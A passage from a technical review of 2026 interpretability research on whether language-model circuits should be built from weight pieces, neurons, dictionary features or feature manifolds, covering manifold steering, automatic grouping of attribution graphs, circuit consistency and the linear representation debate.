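Piece c reads along the direction v_c and writes along the direction u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. The pieces have to add up to the weights, not the activations, so in the animal example one piece could read the elephant direction and another the size direction without counting anything twice.

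A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token. Training pushes these estimates down, but the model's output has to stay nearly the same when the unnecessary pieces are removed. It also has to stay nearly the same when any combination of them is partly or fully present. Otherwise the method could invent a separate piece for every training example, forming a lookup table unrelated to the model's own mechanism. There are too many combinations to test them all, so training samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

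The researchers found 9,972 pieces in use across 24 matrices, and an average token needed 205 of them. They then repeated the procedure with between half and four times as many pieces available. Counted slightly differently, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the features available to them. This is some evidence that the units do not depend on the size of the dictionary.

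The method also works on attention layers. In one layer, a query piece and a key piece, both necessary on almost every token, direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention. The behaviour is therefore spread across heads, although one head shows it most strongly.

But the pieces don't reproduce the model very accurately. Using only the necessary ones raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces also distort the predictions badly. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such a combination, but 40.2 after 320 steps. The method initially gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained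 both for the same objective.

Even individual weights can be interpretable in models designed for it, such as transformers trained so that most weights are zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied such transformers and found that 12 to 31 per cent of the weights each had a single short description.

### What would happen to a rotation?

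Suppose one weight matrix rotates the weekday circle forward by two days. We could try to split this rotation into seven pieces, each of which reads one day's direction and writes the direction of the day two days later. Each day would need only one piece, which seems efficient.

The trouble is that these pieces are linear. A transcoder feature for Thursday can have a threshold that keeps it silent on Wednesday, but a piece of a weight matrix cannot. If the input is Wednesday, the output depends on which of the other pieces are present:

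| Pieces present | Length of the output | Error in its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's | 1.00 | 0° |
| Wednesday's and Thursday's | 1.47 | 19° |
| All seven | 3.50 | 0° |

The seven pieces add up to 3.5 times the rotation. Scaling each by 2/7 would correct the total, but then Wednesday's piece alone would produce an output of length only 0.29. Either way, some combinations of the other six pieces can't be removed safely, so training should not produce this solution. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the same argument for any mechanism that occupies two dimensions.

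Two pieces are enough. For any two perpendicular axes p and q in the plane, with each of length one, the rotation R is

R = (Rp) pᵀ + (Rq) qᵀ

Most days need both pieces. The choice of axes is almost as arbitrary as it is inside a block, although the penalty on necessary pieces slightly favours axes for which one or two of the days need only one piece. Each piece carries just one coordinate of the day, so an analyst would have to join them to get a unit that means "two days later". The researchers have a clustering method that can join pieces based on whether the same tokens need them. They didn't tune it carefully and rarely used it, because most single pieces were already interpretable.

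The resulting unit would be a transformation, not a manifold. The same two pieces would describe the rotation whether the activations lay on a circle or filled the plane, and neither piece specifies where Tuesday is. Like a matrix edge between two blocks, they also describe only a fixed linear step. The researchers say their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not how pieces interact at the neurons. They traced behaviours such as choosing pronouns and closing brackets in detail. They did not test a known rotation in the language model, so the argument that the method would keep one intact is still theoretical.

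### Grouping nodes automatically

Another option is to keep small nodes and combine them afterwards. Grouping the nodes of a single attribution graph into supernodes by hand can take one or two hours. *ADAG*, by the researchers who wrote the study of neuron circuits, automates this. For each neuron in a graph, it records how much of its activation comes from each token of the prompt and how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely answer. Two neurons count as similar if they match in both respects, averaged over the prompts where both appear. An algorithm clusters the neurons, and language models write the labels.

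On questions about state capitals, the method produced a group labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching off this group lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler method, which is to give a language model short descriptions of the features in a graph and ask it to group them. They tested this on 100 questions for Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 questions. In two of the other three, it missed suitable features that were in the graph, and in the third the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, so they affect the model's computation as well as having sensible names.

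Texas is easy to group because it is either present or absent, but a tiled manifold is harder. A graph for a prompt about Tuesday contains a Tuesday feature and perhaps one of its neighbours. Patel and colleagues process one graph at a time, so they can group only the part of the manifold that is active in that graph, whatever label the language model gives it.

*ADAG* combines many prompts, but it sets the similarity of two nodes to zero if they never appear in the same graph. If seven features each respond to one day and every prompt mentions one day, the method has no direct evidence for grouping them. If the prompts also included phrases like "very late on Tuesday" that activated two neighbouring features, and those features had similar enough effects on the answer, the similarities would link each day to the next in a ring.

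The clustering algorithm begins by giving each node coordinates based on such links. For a ring of seven equal links, the first coordinates that distinguish day j from the others are

cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7)

The algorithm would therefore rebuild the circle as an intermediate step, then discard the positions because it outputs only a list of groups. The days of the week could stay in one group or split into arcs, depending partly on how many groups the analyst chooses.

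The method's results for addition look more like arcs. The researchers traced all 10,000 sums in their dataset and formed 256 groups. One group that contributes to 18 + 24 is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, which share a position on a circle with period 100. Another is active when the sum is even, one of the two positions on a circle with period 2. Switching off the second group made the answers 41 and 43 slightly more likely.

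However, neither switching off nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer. The researchers interpret the groups as a collection of heuristics, and the connection with circles is only suggestive. Patel and colleagues also tried arithmetic and found that their labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Grouping by function can reduce the number of nodes, but so far it has recovered parts of a manifold at most. To recover the whole manifold, an analyst has to compare features across its full range, as the Goodfire researchers did with patterns of joint activity, and then work out the features' order.

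### Circuits that change from prompt to prompt

Poor circuits may also have causes other than the choice of unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (May 2026), Li and Subramani measured whether the same units recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether removing a task's circuit harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does (specificity).

They used six tasks, including addition, logic and knowledge questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half the examples. They compared large components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) with individual neurons, and scored both with RelP and with EAP-IG, a method based on integrated gradients:

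| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| The same, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for a task (1 means identical) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across examples but not very specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Neuron circuits are much more specific but vary greatly from one example to the next.

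Tiling would produce this pattern in neurons. If each neuron covers a limited range of sums, then 18 + 24 and 61 + 37 will use different neurons even if the mechanism is the same. But neurons also rarely recurred on knowledge questions, where nobody has identified a manifold, so tiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The size of the circuits may explain some of the variation. A circuit with ten per cent of the neurons has at least 22,900, many of which probably contribute little, whereas the circuits of Arora and colleagues have about 200. But smaller circuits of neurons were still much less consistent than circuits of large components. Some neurons do work across a whole task, such as the 28 that Feucht and colleagues found for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. They selected these by what the neurons write, not by ranking neurons separately for each example.

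The disagreement between scoring methods is harder to attribute to the choice of unit. For large components, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that building circuits from dictionary features doesn't solve the problems of consistency and specificity.

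How researchers test a circuit matters too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that searching for harmful combinations of removals seemed important for identifying which nodes were necessary in its own graphs. The paper says this casts some doubt on circuits from methods that lack such a test.

A new unit wouldn't fix these problems by itself, and the problems can distort comparisons between units. Arora and colleagues found that neurons looked worse than autoencoder features when they used integrated gradients, but about equal when they used RelP.

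## 2026: how widespread feature manifolds are, and who draws what conclusion

Researchers who trace circuits need to know how common manifolds are, whichever unit of analysis they prefer. If only calendar variables, numbers and counts lie on curves, an analyst can group a few dictionary features by hand and leave the rest of the graph alone. If most variables lie on curves, a graph of single directions will be more complex than necessary almost everywhere.

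### Goodfire's case for curves everywhere

In May 2026, Atticus Geiger, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and five colleagues set out Goodfire's position in *The World Inside Neural Networks*. They write that geometric structures "are the data structures of neural networks", on which the networks' operations act. They compare studying the operations alone to working out how a laptop sorts a list without knowing what bits are.

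Goodfire's examples go well beyond calendars and numbers. Image models place colours on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. A genomic model places the tree of life on a complicated manifold, and Goodfire found a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve in a model of epigenetic data. The group calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". The examples show that curved features occur in several kinds of model, but they can't show how common such features are, because nobody knows how many variables researchers have checked without finding a curve.

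In one example, an automatic search that used no labels found a curve of words that rhyme, more or less, with "-ore", running from perfect rhymes such as "door" through "car" to poor ones such as "wire". Goodfire describes the 23 dictionary features that reconstruct the curve as small, apparently unrelated pieces, which slightly overstates the fragmentation because 17 of the 23 feature labels concern words containing the letters "or". An analyst might well have grouped those 17 features, but would probably have described them by spelling and missed the sound. The search matters because nobody had to think of rhyme first. The finding is only about representation, since Goodfire reports no test of whether the model uses this curve to choose rhymes.

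The statement doesn't claim that every concept is curved. Its authors call linear models "surprisingly powerful" and consider sparse autoencoders valuable despite their limits.

### Steering along a curve

Goodfire's other main argument, about control, is that if a variable lies on a curve, moving an activation along the curve should change the output more smoothly than moving it in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?"

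For each answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations over all the questions with that answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, each of which is a list of probabilities, one for each weekday and one for everything else. They used the square roots of these probabilities as the coordinates of a point, and the distance between two points measures how different the outputs are.

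Distances along the two curves were nearly proportional, while straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well. The researchers then moved activations from one answer to another, say from Tuesday to Friday, through 50 points on either the curve or a straight line. They averaged the results over 16 prompts and added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve:

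| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | The same, straight line | Straying when steered along the curve | The same, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved through the days in order from Tuesday to Friday along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. At some points on the line, unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

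The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. For weekdays, months and letters, the resulting paths matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, the R² was 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

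Two further experiments used less familiar shapes. In one, the model learned a grid of arbitrary words from the prompt, and steering along one axis of the grid barely changed the position on the other. In the other, a small video model predicted the movement of a car in a valley. The curve for the car's position folds back on itself, so straight-line distance barely correlated with distance along the output curve (0.06), while distance along the activation curve correlated with it at 0.99. Steering in a straight line blurred the car or made it jump.

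Goodfire's plain-language account, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, describes the match as striking because the two geometries need not have aligned. But some agreement is expected at layer 28 of 32, since only a few layers remain between the activation and the output. The model has also finished the arithmetic by then, as Feucht and colleagues located it around layer 18. The experiments therefore show that the geometry of a finished answer matters for control, but they don't show how the circuit computed that answer.

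A single straight line is also a fairly weak baseline. On the weekday circle introduced earlier, the direct line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, while three short lines through Tuesday and Wednesday stay at least 0.90 from it. Someone who had only the seven directions and knew their order could follow that path, and it might steer nearly as well as the curve. Between the days, the output curve is interpolated from seven averages, so an output close to it isn't necessarily one the model produces on its own.

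Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the right units for causal analysis are coordinates along manifolds. Part of their reason is that researchers who allow arbitrarily complicated units can make almost any explanation work, and fitting the manifold to naturally occurring activations limits this freedom. That constraint is sensible, but a circuit consists of intermediate steps, and they leave steering intermediate variables to future work.

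### Ordered variables without a clean curve

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, asked whether the character-counting curve has counterparts in other tasks. They studied bracket depth, code indentation, position in a table and the order of magnitude of numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each value of a variable they averaged the activations, then counted how many principal components captured 90 per cent of the variance between the averages:

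| Variable | Components needed | Best probe score on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 1 | 98–99.6% |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% |
| Order of magnitude | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

They conclude that clean one-dimensional manifolds appear when the model can compute the variable from the token itself. Variables that require combining information across positions are represented in more dimensions, and orders of magnitude form no orderly shape.

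The variation between tasks is informative, but the explanation for it is doubtful. The token alone can't determine a bracket's depth, because depth depends on all the brackets before it. But the character count also depends on everything since the last newline, and it lies on one of the cleanest curves known. The bracket manifold may not even be a curve. In the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Bassi and Tomar plot, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and depth 0 stands apart. One component would capture most of that arrangement too, and a single direction for "outside all brackets" would explain much of it. Their depth probe was also over 99 per cent accurate on its training data, so it had largely memorised that data.

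The failure on numbers is also hard to interpret, because the labels recorded only the order of magnitude, so one average covered every number from 100 to 999. Averaging over that range would erase the circles for individual digits that other researchers found.

Bassi and Tomar also looked for the twist, the step in which an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku moves one curve onto another. They measured how much each head's query matrix rearranges the distances between averages. On indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models, and the strongly twisting heads in Qwen kept the indentation levels in order. But Bassi and Tomar looked only at queries, and the twist in Claude aligns queries with keys.

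More generally, distances between queries depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in ordinary attention, stretching a head's queries in some directions and shrinking its keys to match leaves every attention score unchanged. The distances between queries change, but the model computes the same function. Position encodings limit this rescaling but don't eliminate it. Some of the gap between Qwen and Gemma could therefore reflect differences in scale that don't affect what either model computes.

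Bassi and Tomar replaced the three leading components of each token's activation with those of a token with a different label. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 93 to 43 per cent, while replacing three random directions had no effect. They say this shows where the information is, but not that the model's output depends on it.

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) also found order that varies by subject. In the pretrained language model it examined, size adjectives formed the tightest sequence, and each ordered concept had its own subspace rather than sharing a general direction for order. An analyst who has found one sequence therefore can't reuse its coordinates for the next.

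### Where a single direction works

Single directions still work for many of the traits people most want to monitor. In their September 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list eleven papers with examples of linear representations and six with counterexamples. The examples include sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and political perspective, while the counterexamples are mostly calendars, numbers and positions. In one study they cover, linear methods detected and steered six traits, including refusal and truthfulness, most effectively at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. The survey includes only papers that discuss the linear representation hypothesis by name, so the ratio of examples to counterexamples reflects researchers' interests as much as how models represent features.

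Whether a variable looks linear also depends on how researchers define it. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time when they classified the piece on a square as black or white, but 99 per cent of the time when they classified it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

To make such claims testable, they propose that a feature is linearly represented, for a given model, layer and dataset, if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

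average loss of (Wx + b) ≤ ε

where x is the activation and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. This is a real improvement on "some features are directions", but it doesn't settle the dispute about manifolds. If W has seven rows, one pointing at each weekday, the largest of the seven outputs always identifies the right day on the circle. The circle therefore counts as linear under a definition from a survey that lists it as a counterexample.

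Yao and colleagues also regard a two-dimensional circle as compatible with linearity, and they argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. Their example is refusal, for which Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed one vector and used it in two interventions. Both worked, but they support different claims. When they added the vector to the activations, its length mattered, which supports a claim about a displacement. Removing the activations' component along the vector supports a claim about a line, because only the line on which the vector lies mattered.

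A steering vector is the average difference between a model's activations with and without a behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how reliably these vectors steer Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed the same way, and when examples with and without the behaviour separated well along the vector. Braun suggests that a line is too simple a model for the behaviours that steer badly. That may be right, but a dataset that mixes several unrelated directions would produce the same pattern, so poor steering isn't evidence that a behaviour is represented along a curve.

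Directions can also depend on one another without forming a curve. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. If these were at right angles, three components would capture about 9 per cent of the variance between them. Three components captured more than 45 per cent in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and more than 33 per cent in one with 70 billion. Steering a word along one direction also changed the model's ratings on the others, roughly in proportion to their cosine similarity. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful, for example, would make the model more likely to call it soft. A graph with the 32 directions as independent nodes would leave out these dependencies, but a flat subspace would describe them without any manifold.

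### Curves that the analysis would produce anyway

Much of the evidence for manifolds comes from one method. Researchers choose a variable with a natural order, write prompts that vary it and little else, average the activations for each value, and plot the principal components. This method is very likely to produce some kind of curve, because the averages trace one by definition if they change gradually with the value, and averaging hides whatever else the activations contain. The existence of a curve is therefore a weak finding, though its shape can still be informative.

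Principal component analysis can also add waves. Shinn studied "phantom oscillations", wave-shaped components that appear in smooth data even when nothing in the data oscillates. In a commentary on that study, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that principal components needn't correspond to the most intuitive explanation of the data.

Suppose a model represented the years of a century with 100 overlapping detectors, each responding most to one year and less to its neighbours. The first principal component would rise from one end of the century to the other, the second would rise and fall, and the third would add another turn. Plotted together, they would form a twisting curve, although the model contained only 100 single directions. The curve would correctly show which years have similar representations, but not whether an analyst should treat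 the curve or the detectors as the parts of a circuit.

In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slowest explain the most variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which describes this pattern, studied networks trained on nuclear physics and argued that their components were real partly because they separated even from odd numbers, which smoothness alone wouldn't do. By this standard, the number circles in Llama 3.1 8B are more convincing than the circle of months, because a circle with period 2 puts 14 and 15 on opposite sides, whereas the circle of months only puts neighbouring months close together.

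*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces that similarity to how often words appear near each other. In ordinary text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the number of months between them. The paper proves that if co-occurrence depends only on separation, for evenly spaced points on a loop, the principal components of simple word embeddings come in pairs of waves, like those in the toy model of the counting curve. The slowest pair makes the circle and the faster ones make the ripples. With many points and an association that falls by a factor of e over half the loop, the first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. Sequences with two ends, such as years, give similar waves.

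Researchers found feature manifolds in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia as well as in large language models. The circle of months survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

This result suggests that curves should be common, because many variables in text probably have the same kind of symmetry. But it also shows that a circle can form without any circuit that depends on it, since a word embedding gives each word one fixed vector and has no later layers that could do calendar arithmetic. This fits the evidence on months in Llama 3.1 8B.

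One partial remedy is to compare several shapes instead of relying on one plot. The method in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) scores each shape the analyst proposes, such as a line or a circle, by how well the distances between activations match it after a linear projection. This can reject a bad guess, but it needs labels and can choose only among the proposed shapes.

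### Looking for a count

There appears to be no agreed figure for how common feature manifolds are, whether measured as a share of features, of variance or of circuits. These three shares could differ greatly. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count uses ten of 10 million dictionary features, but it is active on nearly every token. Its share of the model's circuits is unknown because nobody has a list of those circuits.

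Engels and colleagues and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* both searched for feature manifolds without a fixed list of variables, and each found a few clear cases.

The most direct attempt comes from researchers in Antwerp and Brussels. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained dictionaries whose features respond to squared projections:

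z = Σ λⱼ (vⱼ · x)²

where the vⱼ are perpendicular directions and the λⱼ are weights. With two directions and equal weights, z is the same all the way round the weekday circle, so one feature can detect "a weekday" whichever day it is. The number of directions with substantial weights shows how many dimensions the feature uses.

Dooms and colleagues found that five dimensions were enough to describe most features well at layer 18 of a small Qwen 3.5 model. Many features needed only one, and a long tail needed more. Letting features combine several directions also improved reconstruction at every layer they tested. They conclude that multidimensional geometry is highly prevalent, but that the dominant concepts are often close to linear.

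These numbers can't be used as a count of manifolds. They depend on the requirement that each feature combine only a few directions. When the researchers removed that requirement, most features used nearly all the available dimensions. A feature with several dimensions also needn't contain a curve. One holds separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.", and others combine unrelated directions. A feature in which "drug" lies among coffee, smoking and alcohol is closer to a manifold. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the model uses any of these shapes.

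### Who concludes what

Most of the researchers in this debate accept that some variables lie on curves. They disagree much more about what circuits should be made of:

| Researchers | How common manifolds are | Whether circuits need them as units |
|---|---|---|
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Widespread | Yes, as coordinates along the manifold |
| Engels and colleagues | Real, with few clear cases found | Yes, in some tasks |
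| Mendel | Probably everywhere | Undecided |
| Gurnee and colleagues | No estimate | Sometimes the simpler of two true descriptions |
| Olah | No estimate | No, since a manifold is a continuous family of directions |
| Dooms and colleagues | Highly prevalent, alongside many near-linear concepts | No circuits traced |
| Lee and colleagues | Depends on the model, layer, feature and data | No position |

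Olah's position on the unit of analysis doesn't depend on how common feature manifolds are, because it allows for any number of them. Bushnaq would start from pieces of the weights, and Arora and colleagues from neurons, so the number of manifolds in the activations wouldn't decide their choice of unit either. The capacity result of Garg and colleagues supports directions in theory, but it can't show which variables a trained model stores as directions.

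Much of the case that feature manifolds are widespread comes from one company, Goodfire. Its researchers led or took part in the work on steering, dictionaries, blocks and calendar arithmetic, and eleven of the dictionary paper's twelve authors also worked on the steering paper. Goodfire expects neural geometry to make models easier to control, so it has a stake in the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities have found curves independently, but the claim that manifolds are the natural units for explaining and controlling models has much less outside support.

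Goodfire's researchers have also produced some of the best evidence against a simple version of their own view. They helped show that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add months on the circle of months, and they led the work on decomposing weights instead of activations. Wurgaft and colleagues say their methods remain untested on refusal, sycophancy and persuasion. They write that the right object for such concepts might be movement over manifolds, a combination of several geometric structures, or something else.
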